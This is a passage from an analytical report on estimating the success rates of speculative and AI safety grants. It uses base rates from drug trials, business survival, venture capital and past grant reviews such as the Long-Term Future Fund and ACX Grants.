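Even with these records, researchers' estimates of the overall success rate differ by a factor of two. *Clinical development success rates for investigational drugs* (Hay, Thomas and colleagues, 2014) covers more than 7,300 development paths at 835 companies. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2019) uses 406,038 trial records covering over 21,000 compounds. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* reports a more recent analysis of 10,954 development programmes from Biomedtracker, a commercial database. For older figures, Knowledge Portal summarises a 1984 study by Sheck and colleagues,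 and BioPharma Dive reports the McKinsey estimates over several periods.

| Source | Period | Share of drugs or programmes that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Sheck and colleagues, in Knowledge Portal | Human trials permitted in 1963–1974 | 8.5% to 13.7%, depending on the starting years |
| McKinsey, in BioPharma Dive | 1996–1999 | 16.4% |
| McKinsey, in BioPharma Dive | 2008–2011 | 7.5% |
| McKinsey, in BioPharma Dive | 2012–2014 | 11.6% |
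| BIO's *New Study Shows the Rate of Drug Approvals Lower than Previously Reported* (2014), on the results of Hay and colleagues | 2003–2011 | About 10% |
| MIT Sloan's *Measuring the risks and rewards of drug development* (2018), on the results of Wong and colleagues | 2000–2015 | Nearly 14% |
| Biomedtracker, in In Vivo | Ten years to 2020 | 7.9% |
| Biomedtracker, in In Vivo | 2014–2023 | 6.7% |

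Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers count as one project. Companies often test the same drug for several diseases. Suppose a company tests ten drugs for four diseases each, and two win approval for one disease each. The success rate is 20% per drug but 5% per combination of drug and disease. The Biomedtracker analysis counts these combinations. Hay and colleagues also separated a drug's lead disease from the others. A funder who backs a drug across all its diseases should prefer the rate per drug, while one who pays for a trial in a single disease needs the rate per combination.

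Gaps in the records can also distort estimates of success rates. A database may list a drug in Phase 1 and Phase 3 but not in Phase 2, although the drug presumably got through it. If 100 drugs enter Phase 1, 60 go on to Phase 2, 20 to Phase 3 and 12 to approval, the true success rate is 12%. But if the Phase 2 entries are missing for ten of the drugs that reached Phase 3, an analyst who counts only recorded steps finds 50 of 100 drugs entering Phase 2, 10 of those 50 entering Phase 3, and 12 of 20 winning approval. Multiplying these rates gives 6%, half the true rate. Filling in the missing steps, or following each drug from beginning to end, gives 12%. Missing failures make the estimate too high, as can happen if companies drop drugs quietly and the database never lists them.

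Measured success rates also depend on which companies are studied. Hay and colleagues note that two landmark earlier studies relied on the pipelines of 50 and 10 pharmaceutical companies. According to BIO, a US biotechnology trade body, previous reports had put the approval rate at one in five or six. Some of the difference from Hay and colleagues' rate may reflect the smaller and more specialised companies they added, and some the later period. Hay and colleagues included BIO staff and employees of the firm that owned the database, so the larger analysis by Wong and colleagues is a useful comparison. Wong, Siah and Lo corrected that analysis in a *Corrigendum* (2018) because a spreadsheet formatting error had corrupted some of its rates for Phases 2 and 3. Phase rates copied from an early version may therefore be wrong.

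Overall rates also combine diseases with very different success rates. MIT Sloan gives approval rates of 33.4% for infectious-disease vaccines and 3.4% for cancer drugs. If the industry starts more cancer projects, the average falls even if no disease has become harder to treat. The 14% average would be a poor prior for either a vaccine or a cancer drug.

Finally, the period measured can change the result. Sheck and colleagues counted approvals within eight years of permission to begin human trials, so they missed drugs that succeeded later. The McKinsey estimates each cover three or four years and change from 7.5% to 11.6% between neighbouring periods. BioPharma Dive compares them with a BIO estimate of 9.6% for a decade.

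Some of the latest fall, from 7.9% to 6.7%, may come from better recording of failures. The two ten-year periods share seven years, so if every year counted equally, the success rate in the three new years would have to be about four percentage points lower than in the three they replaced. That is possible, but Citeline, which published the newer analysis, mentions that the fall coincided with an enhancement to the database.

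### Multiplying conditional probabilities

Mansfield's formula and the drug phases use the same method, which also works for a grant. The modeller lists the stages that a project must pass, estimates the chance of passing each one given that it passed those before, and multiplies. For three stages A, B and C:

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The formula is exact, so any error comes from the inputs. Companies use similar probabilities to discount the expected sales of products under development. IRI's *TVP*, a guide to measuring industrial research, suggests that trends in these probabilities can indicate how enthusiastic people are about a programme. If enthusiasm raises several probabilities in the same chain, the errors multiply, so four estimates that are each 20% too high make the overall probability about twice what it should be.

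A common mistake is to use an overall success rate where the calculation needs the rate given success at the previous stage. The imagined testing tool from the first section has a 60% chance of meeting its technical goals and a 25% chance of outside use if it does, so its overall chance of outside use is 15%. A modeller who multiplies 60% by that 15% gets 9%, which counts the risk of technical failure twice.

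The same error is harder to notice when success at each stage depends on something the modeller can't see, such as the team's ability. Suppose half of all teams are strong and pass each of three stages 90% of the time, while the other half are weak and pass each stage 30% of the time. The average pass rate across all teams is 60% per stage, so treating the stages as independent gives 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 22%. In fact, 38% of teams pass all three. Weak teams fail more often, so strong teams make up a growing share of those that remain, and the pass rate rises to 75% at the second stage and 84% at the third.

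Dependence between stages can also make the product of their success rates too high. Setting an easy technical target may raise a team's chance of meeting it from 60% to 90% but lower the chance that anyone wants the result from 25% to 10%. The chance of use is then 9%, but a modeller who multiplied the new 90% by the old 25% would get 23%.

A modeller can also make almost any project look very unlikely to succeed by dividing it into many stages and giving each a cautious-sounding 80% chance. Five such stages give an overall chance of 33%, ten give 11% and twenty give 1%. Dividing a stage doesn't change the chance of passing it, so the probabilities of its parts must multiply to the original figure. Suppose a team has a 60% chance of building a working tool, and the modeller splits this into hiring an engineer and then building the tool. If hiring has a 90% chance, building the tool after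 a successful hire must have a 67% chance. Many later stages should have probabilities well above 90%, as applications for drug approval do.

Long chains of stages also tend to leave out other routes to success. A team that fails to hire an engineer may find a partner who has one. So a modeller should include a stage only if failing it would usually end the project, and add the chance of success by other routes. Three or four stages are often enough. If a base rate exists for the whole path, the modeller should compare it with the product of the stage probabilities and look for a reason if the two differ greatly.

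### What carries over to AI safety research

The same method applies to AI safety grants, including matching the rate to the project's current stage. The hypothetical testing tool has a 15% chance of outside use when the team applies, 17% once the team has released it, and 25% once it has met its technical goals. A funder considering a renewal should use one of the later figures.

The rates are much harder to transfer. Stevens and Burley's table would give a safety project a success rate of anything from 0.8% to 25%, depending on whether it resembles a small project or a major development. An untested proposal from one researcher seems closer to a small project, but commercial success is a more demanding criterion than use by two laboratories, and a safety tool can be valuable without making a profit.

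Drug success rates are based on a regulator's dated decision on each application. AI safety research has no comparable body, so two funders could record different outcomes for the same project, as GAO and DARPA did for the work on biofouling. Safety researchers also do not have to finish one stage before starting another. A company normally needs trial results before it can sell a drug, but an AI developer can use a safety method before its inventors have tested it properly.

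Funders can collect data on success rates faster when projects are short. Citeline uses a ten-year window because clinical development typically takes that long, but many AI safety grants last only a year or two. A funder who recorded the stage reached by each of 100 grants could have usable success rates for each stage within a few years. If 60 grants met their technical goals and 15 of those found outside users, the estimated chance of use after technical success would be 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 37%. However, the data would become outdated faster than a drug company's, since a method that works on one year's models may fail on the next year's.

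## Survival and results of start-ups, new charities and new research organisations

Many AI safety grants pay people to found an organisation or keep one running. An organisation can fail in more ways than a single project, because it also has to hire staff, raise more money and stay open long enough to be useful. Governments record how long new businesses last, and investors record what they earned from some of them. Both can inform a forecast for a new research organisation, though neither measures the good it would do.

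### How long new businesses last

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics groups businesses by when they opened and counts how many are still open each year. The loan-comparison company LendingTree gives the resulting closure rates up to March 2025 in *22.1% of New US Businesses Close Within a Year*. The table converts these to survival rates and adds the bureau's own figures for businesses that opened in March 2013.

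| Age | All businesses, latest data | Professional, scientific and technical services, latest data | Information, latest data | All businesses opened in March 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 77.9% | 74.5% | 71.6% | 79.6% |
| 5 years | 51.4% | 50.8% | 45.7% | 50.6% |
| 10 years | 34.7% | 34.3% | 30.0% | 34.7% |

Most AI safety organisations would probably fall under one of the two industries in the table, but the choice of industry makes little difference to the survival rate. Across the 19 industries that LendingTree ranks, five-year survival ranges from 46% in information to 62% in agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting.

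The year of opening also has a fairly small effect on survival. Axios (2025) reports a five-year survival rate of 51.6% for businesses that opened in the year to March 2019. Rim (2025), in *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years*, notes that businesses from 2018–19 had the highest five-year survival rate on record, but this was only about one percentage point above the rate for 2013. Businesses that opened just before or during a downturn, such as those from 2001 and 2006–07, typically did worse. If a forecaster knows nothing else about a new business, a 50% chance of lasting five years is a well-supported prior.

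The latest rates at one, five and ten years come from three different groups of businesses, so a forecaster shouldn't combine them. Washington state, for example, has the lowest one-year closure rate of any state (17.5%) and the highest five-year closure rate (57.8%). The first figure is for businesses that opened in the year to March 2024, and the second is for those that opened four years earlier.

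The 2013 figures follow the same group of businesses throughout, so they show how the risk of closure changes with age. About 20% of the businesses closed in their first year. Of those still open at the start of each later year, 13% closed in the second year, 8.5% in the fifth and 7.7% in the tenth. A new business had a 51% chance of lasting five years, while one that had already lasted five years had a 69% chance of lasting another five. A funder renewing a grant to an established organisation should therefore assume a higher survival rate than one paying to found a new organisation.

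The official data also exclude some of the earliest failures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures a business's age from the time it first has employees. If a founder receives a grant, spends six months looking for colleagues and gives up before hiring anyone, the attempt isn't counted. A funder who makes grants before the first hire should expect fewer than 78% of the funded attempts to be operating a year later.

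### Why survival is a weak success criterion

Survival rates measure only whether a business is still open, so one that has achieved very little can count as a success. If two people found an organisation, finish a useful testing tool in 18 months, hand it to a larger institute and close, their organisation would count as a failure. The official rates also track individual locations rather than whole companies, so they can record a closure when a company shuts one office and carries on elsewhere.

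Survival partly reflects access to money. Rim suggests that government loans and stimulus during the pandemic may have helped the businesses of 2018–19 reach their record survival rate. Survival depends even more on access to money for an AI safety organisation with only one or two funders, because it stays open for as long as they renew their grants. A funder that cites its grantees' survival as evidence that it chose well is partly measuring its own willingness to keep funding them.

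Researchers cannot always tell whether an organisation has survived. In *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) studied US start-ups using a commercial database that listed some companies as still private, although they had received no new financing for several years. They called these companies the "living dead" and concluded that one that had gone three years without new investment was probably bankrupt. A research organisation can also appear active if its website stays online after the staff have left.

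Survival rates are more useful for estimating how long a grant will bring benefits. Suppose a funder values an organisation's work at $1 million a year and plans for five years. Multiplying $5 million by the 51% chance of surviving five years gives about $2.5 million, which is too low because organisations that close in the third or fourth year have already done some work. At the survival rates of the 2013 businesses, the average organisation would operate for about 3.4 of the five years, so the estimate should be about $3.4 million. This assumes that the work is equally valuable every year. If nearly all the value comes from a result in the fifth year, multiplying by 51% is correct.

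### How often venture investments lose money

Investors use a stricter criterion than survival. Venture capital firms buy shares in young companies that might grow very large, and they succeed only if they can later sell the shares for more than they paid. Many of them say that, as a rule of thumb, a third of the companies in a typical successful portfolio fail, a third return roughly the amount invested and a third do well.

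*Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think* (Levine, 2014) reports data from the venture capital firm Correlation Ventures on more than 21,000 financings in 2004–2013. Of these, 65% returned less than was invested and 4% returned at least ten times the investment. *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much* (Levine, 2019) reports that Correlation repeated the analysis for the following period and found nearly the same result, despite a strong market. Kerr and colleagues used a different database and counted companies instead of financings. They also cite a study of eleven early-stage venture firms and had access to the records of one large, successful firm. The industry newsletter Confluence VC Weekly relays figures from the investment firm VenCap, but these are harder to check.

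| Source | Investments counted | Lost money | Returned about 5 times the cost or more | Returned 10 times the cost or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, in Levine | Over 21,000 financings, 2004–2013 | 65% | 10% | 4% |
| Correlation, in Levine | Financings in the decade to 2019 | Almost two-thirds | – | Under 4% |
| Kerr and colleagues | US start-ups first funded in 1985–2009 | 55% | 6% | – |
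| Eleven early-stage firms, in Kerr and colleagues | Investments by those firms | 64% | 8% | – |
| One large firm, in Kerr and colleagues | Investments over about ten years | About 60% | 10% | – |
| VenCap, in Confluence VC Weekly | 11,350 companies over four decades | Over half | – | – |

According to the sources, most venture investments lose money, but some figures count companies and others count financings. A financing is one round of investment, and a company may have several. If one company succeeds after five rounds and four others fail after one round each, 20% of the companies have succeeded, but five of the nine financings went to a successful company. Counting financings could raise or lower the reported returns, because investors in later rounds usually pay a higher price and earn a smaller multiple. The figures for companies are more comparable to grants that found an organisation.

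The 55% from Kerr and colleagues is probably too low. Exit prices were missing for many acquisitions, so the researchers assumed that the buyers had paid 1.5 times what investors had put in. Their own research suggested that most of these acquisitions were fire sales, in which case the investors lost money. The generous assumption was deliberate, and their results held under a wide range of others.

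In VenCap's data, 22.6% of the companies were complete write-offs, but most of the companies worth less than their cost still had some value. Similarly, a charity that misses its main goal may still train researchers or publish something useful, so a funder who treats every disappointing organisation as worthless may be too pessimistic.

Founders do worse than investors on a similar measure. Hall and Woodward (2010) studied the founders of venture-backed companies over about 20 years and found that almost three-quarters received nothing when their company was sold, listed or closed. The average payment was still $5.8 million because a few founders received more than a billion dollars, which implies an average of over $20 million among those who received anything. The $5.8 million figure is needed to estimate the total wealth that such companies create for founders, but it would badly mislead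 a founder deciding whether to leave a salaried job.

These companies are also far from typical new businesses. According to Kerr and colleagues, only about 1,000 US companies received venture capital for the first time in 2010, while hundreds of thousands of new businesses open in a normal year. Information technology and life sciences together received 78% of the funding. Most of these companies still lost money for their investors, even though professionals had chosen them from a very large number of candidates.

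### When one success carries the portfolio

Venture capital can be a good investment despite a high rate of losses, because a few successes can make up for the losses. In the table, three imaginary investors each put $1 million into ten companies.

| Investor | What the ten companies return, in $ million | Share that made a profit | Total return on $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 20 | 20% | $25 million |
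| B | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 5 | 20% | $10 million |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 40% | $8 million |

Investors A and B have the same success rate, but A more than doubles its $10 million while B only breaks even. C succeeds twice as often as either but loses money. One company accounts for 80% of A's return, and without it A would have lost half of its investment.

The success rate and the average return are therefore separate quantities, and a grant model needs both. A modeller could give each company in A's portfolio a 20% chance of success and value each success at $11.5 million, the average of the two. Including the two companies that broke even, this gives the correct return of $2.5 million for each $1 million invested. If the modeller instead treated the $3 million company as a typical success, the estimate would fall to $0.8 million, and the funder would reject an excellent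 portfolio. Modelling several sizes of success separately makes this error less likely.

Real venture returns are similarly concentrated. In the data that Kerr and colleagues used, the 6% of start-ups that returned more than five times their cost produced about half of all the money returned. Some investments return far more. The venture firm Sequoia invested $12.5 million in Google in 1999, and by 2005 its stake was worth over $4 billion, about 320 times as much.

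The best investors owe their results mainly to the size of their successes. Chen's *Why startups are hard* reports that funds returning more than five times their investors' money had about the same share of losing investments as funds returning two to three times. The venture firm a16z finds that, among investments returning more than ten times their cost, the average return was about 20 times in good funds and almost 70 times in great ones. The great funds also had more of these investments, so their success rate did matter when success means returning more than ten times the cost. Both sources are investors writing about their own industry, but their results fit the skewed returns in the independent research.

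Small portfolios often contain no large success. If each investment has a 4% chance of returning ten times its cost and the results are independent, about two-thirds of portfolios with ten investments will have no such success. With 20 investments, 44% will still have none. Levine gives the example of a $100 million fund that invests in 20 companies and earns average returns. The fund receives about $206 million before fees, almost $100 million of it from the largest successes, but it has only 0.8 of these on average. A fund that has none loses money for its investors after fees.

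A grantmaker can therefore learn little from a few years of results about whether a hits-based strategy is working. A funder with 30 grants, each with a 4% chance of a very large success, has a 29% chance of seeing none even if its estimates are exactly right. It would need about 75 grants to reduce that chance to 5%. In the meantime, it can learn more from intermediate results, such as how many organisations produced work that outsiders used.

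When few investments succeed, it is hard to tell skilled funders from lucky ones. Jackson and Strebulaev (2026), in *Human Capital in Venture Capital*, compiled data on more than 100,000 people at US venture firms. Fewer than 40% of those with any investments had ever been credited with a successful one, and 5% of them generated 90% of the profits. Skill may well matter, but this concentration doesn't prove it. If everyone made ten investments, each with a 5% chance of success regardless of who made it, about 40% of people would have at least one success by luck alone.

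### How the funder's strategy changes the success rate

A funder's success rate also depends on how readily it funds uncertain ideas and how quickly it stops. Kerr and colleagues give an example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. Its expected value is $100, so funding it outright loses $10 on average. Suppose the investor can first run a test that the project has a 10% chance of passing, and that passing raises its chance of success to 10%. The investor then pays the $110 only if the project passes, when it is worth $1,000 on average, for an expected gain of $890. Since the project passes one time in ten, the opportunity is worth $89 before the cost of the test.

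A $20 test leaves the overall chance of success at 1%, but it changes the plan's average result from a $10 loss to a $69 gain. The investor abandons 90% of projects after the test and still makes money on average. A small first grant to a new AI safety organisation can serve as a similar test if the results help predict success and the funder is willing to stop funding when they are poor.

Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, found that venture investors increasingly gave a little money and limited supervision to a larger number of start-ups, and were more likely to abandon them. The success rate of such investors would be too low to use for a funder that backs a few organisations after months of investigation.

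Ewens and colleagues found that the strategy also led investors to favour innovations whose prospects could be tested quickly and cheaply over complex technologies, where early experiments cost more and reveal less. Kerr and colleagues describe how venture firms invested in solar power and biofuels, then largely withdrew after learning that these technologies had to be built at large scale before anyone knew whether they worked. An AI safety funder that copied the strategy could favour a testing tool with results in six months over a more promising theoretical programme that needs five years.

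Small research firms go through a similar process in the US Small Business Innovation Research programme, which first pays for a feasibility study (Phase I) and then for fuller development (Phase II). The share of firms that move from Phase I to Phase II is hard to use as a base rate for research, because a firm needs another award to continue. If an agency can fund only half of Phase II applicants, at most half can advance, however good their results were. Sales are closer to evidence of use, but a model should specify how much a firm has to sell. A firm that sells one prototype for $10,000 after receiving $1 million has not shown that many people want the product.

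### Survivorship bias

People often study success by looking at organisations that still exist. Leaving out those that have disappeared causes an error called survivorship bias, which can be large. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018) covers 569,419 businesses, of which only 102,360 (18%) were still open in March 2017. The whole group lost about 1.8 million of its original 4.1 million jobs, so the number of jobs per business opened, including those that closed, fell from 7.3 to about 4.1. Looking only at the survivors would suggest that new businesses grow quickly, because their average rose from 9.1 jobs in 1995 to 22.7 in 2017.

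Some survivors grew, but the average size of survivors also rises when small businesses close more often than large ones, even if no business hires anyone. A researcher who looked only at businesses open in 2017 could not separate these two effects.

The remedy is to list organisations when they are founded and follow all of them, as the bureau does. Suppose funders helped to start 40 AI safety organisations in 2021 and 22 still exist in 2026. Outside laboratories use the work of 11 of the 22, as well as tools from two that closed. A directory of current organisations would give a success rate of 50% (11 of 22), but the rate for the whole group is 33% (13 of 40).

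Changes of direction can produce a further error. If three of the 13 successful organisations dropped the plan the funder originally supported and succeeded with something else, only 25% of all the organisations succeeded with their original plan, compared with 33% that succeeded with any plan. A funder who values a particular project should use the 25%, while one who mainly backs the founders and would be happy with any useful result can use the 33%. Funders have to choose between these rates before anyone looks at the outcomes, because otherwise it is tempting to count every change of direction as a success.

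Records of old grants are usually a better source for such a list than a current directory, because funders made them before they knew how the organisations would turn out. If the researcher still can't find out what happened to six of the 40 organisations, they can report the success rate as a range, from 33% if all six failed to 48% if all six succeeded. Dropping the six would give 38%, which is probably too high, since failed organisations are harder to trace. Kerr and colleagues found this pattern among start-ups, where most companies with missing values had probably done badly.

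### Using business records for charities and AI safety organisations

A charity can survive without being useful for longer than most businesses can, because its money usually comes from donors rather than from the people it is meant to help. It can continue for years if it persuades those donors. Business survival rates are therefore better evidence of how long a charity might last than of whether it will achieve anything.

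Venture returns are an imperfect guide to the value of AI safety organisations. An investor's return is a definite amount of money, but nobody can sell a share in a safety organisation, so someone has to judge how much good it did. An investor can also lose no more than the money invested, whereas a safety organisation could do harm, for instance by giving a developer false confidence in a dangerous AI model. A grant model that sets the value of every failure at zero leaves out such harm.

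Incubators, which help people to found organisations, are well placed to produce better figures because they know which organisations they launched and when, and can report on all of them, including those that closed. Ambitious Impact (formerly Charity Entrepreneurship) incubates charities, and other programmes incubate AI safety organisations. A funder of an incubator should also count the participants who never founded anything. If 20 people enter a programme and start eight organisations, of which four do well, the success rate is 50% per organisation launched, but the programme has produced one successful organisation for every five participants.

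An incubator that grades its own organisations has an interest in a high success rate, and its staff may judge an organisation partly by how promising it still looks. An outside evaluator using a criterion written down at launch would provide stronger evidence. If only the incubator's grades are available, a funder can still rely on its more objective data, such as closures and money raised from donors with no connection to the programme.

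## Retrospective reviews of speculative and AI safety grants

The closest reference class for a small AI safety grant is other small AI safety grants, and a few people have reviewed the outcomes of some of these. The reviews are short, and most rely on one person's judgment or on the grantees' own reports. But unlike records of drug trials and defence programmes, they cover people and budgets much like those in a new application.

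### Sempere's review of the Long-Term Future Fund

Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) reviewed 23 grants that the fund had made in November 2018 and April 2019, so the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Some worked on AI safety, and others had different aims, such as running a community centre in Moscow.

Sempere worked largely alone. He searched briefly for each grantee on Google and on the online forums LessWrong and the EA Forum, hoping to get most of the value of a full evaluation in a fifth of the time. He left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

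| Outcome | Grants | Money | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $29,800 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | $29,500 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 | $26,700 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | $36,700 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | $48,000 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | $34,900 |

The base rate from this table ranges from 26% to 74%, depending on what a funder counts as success and how they treat the six grants in the fifth row.

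| Definition of the success rate | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations, among all grants | 6 of 23 | 26% |
| Beat expectations, among grants with enough information | 6 of 17 | 35% |
| Met or beat expectations, by money | $325,750 of $803,650 | 41% |
| Met or beat expectations, among all grants | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Met or beat expectations, among grants with enough information | 11 of 17 | 65% |
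| Met or beat expectations, if all six unknown grants did so | 17 of 23 | 74% |

Sempere himself gives a success rate of 30% to 40% but does not show how he calculated it. The 35% in the second row falls within his range, and the 41% measured by money is just above it.

The rate by money is lower than the rate by count mainly because the six grants with unknown outcomes were larger than average. Among the 17 grants with enough information, the rates are nearly the same (63% by money and 65% by count), so the table gives no evidence that larger grants fail more often. A funder estimating the probability that a single new grant will succeed should normally use a rate by count.

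### How the missing outcomes change the rate

Each of the six grants with unknown outcomes moves the success rate by about four percentage points. Counting them all as failures gives 48%, and leaving them out gives 65%, which assumes they succeeded at the same rate as the rest. If two of the six succeeded, the rate would be 57%.

Sempere at first took a lack of online traces as a sign of failure. When he followed up on some of the grants, he learned that some grantees had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard to judge. So the 48% probably understates delivery. The 65% is probably too high, because people whose projects fail have little to post online.

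The best way to count grants with unknown outcomes also depends on the success criterion. A researcher can finish a report without putting it online, so finding nothing in a search is weak evidence that the work wasn't delivered. It is stronger evidence that others didn't use the work, since people who use a tool or build on a paper often mention it publicly. A funder interested in use should therefore count most of the unknown grants as failures.

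Including the five grants that Sempere left out widens the range further. If those five and the six with unknown outcomes all failed, 11 of 28 grants (39%) met expectations, and if they all succeeded, 22 of 28 (79%) did. The sample is also small. Even if all 23 outcomes were known and 11 were successes, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 29% to 67%.

### What "as expected" measures

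When a commenter asked whose expectations he meant, Sempere answered that he had judged each grant by whether it achieved the purpose given in the fund's written rationale, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed.

Some of these purposes were modest. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) lists grants for a one-day biosecurity summit, a research assistant for a project on AI strategy role-play, and two years of postdoctoral research at Harvard. A summit meets its purpose largely by taking place, so "as successful as expected" can mean little more than that it happened.

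Sempere published two of his individual evaluations, which use different criteria. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His average audience rose from about 20,000 views per video to 107,000 for the nine he made after the grant, and Sempere rated the result as better than expected. The views are evidence that people watched the videos, but it remained unknown whether the videos produced any researchers or donors, which Sempere thought was probably the deciding factor. The Moscow community centre received $50,000, and its organiser reported that the grant had kept it open until 2020, when it became financially independent. Sempere rated this result as expected, though the evidence mostly shows that the centre stayed open.

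The ratings are also hard to interpret because nobody had written the expectations down as numbers. Suppose the fund thought a grant had a 10% chance of starting an important line of research and would otherwise achieve nothing. If it achieves nothing, one evaluator could rate it "as expected" because this was the most likely result, while another could rate it worse than expected because the average result was better than nothing. A funder therefore can't use a rating of "as expected" to check whether the 10% estimate was right.

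GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, avoids this problem because its original grant analyses contain numbers. In its "lookbacks", staff redo the cost-effectiveness analysis using what they have learned since the grant, then compare the result with the original estimates. The first two lookbacks covered grants of $17 million and $7.5 million for health programmes in Nigeria. The smaller grant was more than 200 times the average in Sempere's sample, so it could justify a much more expensive review.

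Sempere's findings about which grantees succeeded may be more useful than his overall success rate. Grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seem to have done significantly better. In the comments, he added that conferences and workshops generally took place as planned, and that the researchers who did less well seemed to have less definite plans. But he warned that he might be calling a plan indefinite because he knew it had failed. Past experience is less open to this bias because a funder can check it when the application arrives.

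### ACX Grants after one year and after three

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, runs ACX Grants, which funds speculative projects in science, policy, animal welfare, AI safety and other fields. He has published follow-ups on 73 grants, 40 from a first round in late 2021 and 33 from a second in early 2024. The grants totalled about $3 million, an average of roughly $41,000, which is close to the size of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that a third round funded 42 of 654 applications, about 6%.

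After one year, Alexander asked the first 40 grantees to rate their own progress from 1 to 10, where 5 meant about as well as expected. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Project Updates* (2022) contains 33 public scores. Twenty-four were above 5, four were exactly 5 and five were below. By their own account, 85% of these grantees had met or beaten expectations. The average, including some scores that Alexander kept private, was 6.5.

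Alexander offers three possible explanations. The grantees might have underestimated their chances when they applied or overstated their progress, or things might really have gone better than expected. The third is plausible because a new funder, the FTX Future Fund, started making much larger grants soon afterwards, and several of the projects received them.

Some individual scores support the second explanation. A team building tutoring software gave itself 5 out of 10 after finding that its original plan probably wouldn't work. A grantee who was supposed to write forecasting questions for charities gave himself 6, although he had put the project aside for better-funded forecasting work. His career was going well, so the score may be honest, but it is weak evidence of how likely a grant is to produce what it pays for.

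The second follow-up, Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025), contains the grantees' own accounts with Alexander's comments, but no scores. By a count of its entries, 13 of the 40 older grantees (33%) and 4 of the 33 newer ones (12%) sent no update. Some may never have seen the request, since many grantees told Alexander it had gone to their spam folder.

The grantees who didn't reply had very different results. One was the Good Science Project, whose proposals for reforming federal science funding have influenced Congress. Alexander counts it among his most impressive grants. Another was Seeds of Science, an unconventional journal that published about two dozen articles in 2023 and 2024 and closed in 2025. He could find nothing about two of the newer projects. Counting every silent grantee as a failure would be wrong here, as it was for Sempere.

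Even a complete reply can leave it unclear whether a grant succeeded. One grant supported a ballot measure to introduce approval voting in Seattle, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. The city council put a rival reform on the same ballot, and some council members hoped that neither would pass. The rival reform passed narrowly. Alexander asks whether this was a success, and the answer depends on whether the funder wanted approval voting or any change to the voting system.

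Alexander is most ambivalent about his science grants. Many produced published papers, but he finds it hard to tell whether the papers changed anything. These projects met the first or second success criterion in a grant model, but whether they met the third or fourth is unknown.

The same gap appears among the five grants most plainly for AI safety. An anonymous graduate student who received help with job interviews became a professor and now leads AI safety research. Luca De Leo, who wanted to enter the field, runs an AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires. A planned workshop took place, and Good Ancestors, an Australian lobbying organisation, gave evidence on AI to the country's Senate. Apart Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, was still operating but seemed to need money urgently. At least four of the five delivered what the grant was for. Alexander claims a large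 effect on the world only for Good Ancestors, which he credits with making the Australian government take the risks of AI more seriously. This is his own estimate, and he says his programme helped to found the organisation.

Alexander also tries to estimate the value of the whole programme. He values the start-ups that came out of it at roughly $50 million and assumes that a very early investor would have owned 5% of them, a stake worth $2.5 million. Start-ups were about a fifth of the grants, so if the charitable projects did equally well, they were worth another $10 million. The total of $12.5 million is about four times the programme's cost. Most of that depends on assuming that the charitable projects did as well as the start-ups, and whether they did is the main thing a review would need to find out. Alexander treats the calculation as a sanity check and notes that much of the start-up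 value came from one company, the prediction market Manifold.

If a fifth of the 73 grants went to start-ups, about 15 start-ups received one. Alexander found evidence that three of them had reached a value of $1 million or more, which gives a rough base rate of 20%. However, the valuations are old, and the newer companies have had little time to grow.

### A panel of judges

In a related experiment, investors funded 18 small projects connected with forecasting, and Alexander and Manifold promised to buy the results at whatever five judges thought they were worth. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini Grants Results* reports that at the judges' median valuation, only one of the 18 projects (6%) was worth more than its investors had paid. Alexander and his partner Austin Chen then raised the price for two projects they especially liked, which brought the number to three (17%).

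This success criterion is stricter than Sempere's because it compares a project's value with its price. The best performer was a course on rational thinking at the University of Maryland. An investor had paid $300 for it, and the judges valued it at $7,500 after it attracted 60 students rather than the expected ten or so. A good project with a high price could fail the same test. The judges valued The Base Rate Times, a website that presents forecasts in the style of a newspaper, at $6,000, but its founder had asked for a valuation of $20,000 and found no investors.

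The judges also disagreed widely about one project, an attempt to set up a similar market for investigative journalism in India. The median valuation was $1,000, but one judge valued it at $50,000, more than twice what the other judges gave all 18 projects combined. The project was unfinished, so the judges were partly forecasting its value. Sempere's review had only one judge, and nobody knows how many of his 23 ratings a second judge would have changed.

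In *Austin's Scores*, Chen, who was both an investor and a judge, doubts that the investors, himself included, were good at picking the eventual winners. He also thinks Alexander chose better projects in the first round of ACX Grants, but notes that that round's larger grants may have attracted more serious applicants.

### Later funding as a sign of success

Manifold's founders also created Manifund, which gives AI safety experts, called regrantors, budgets to grant as they see fit. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) looks back at some of these grants to raise money for the next round. Its main example is the $143,000 that four regrantors gave in 2023 to the researchers who founded Timaeus, a group that studies how structure forms inside AI models during training. Timaeus later merged with an organisation called Resolution and received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund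 calculates that if the $143,000 had been an investment, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has budgeted for regranting so far.

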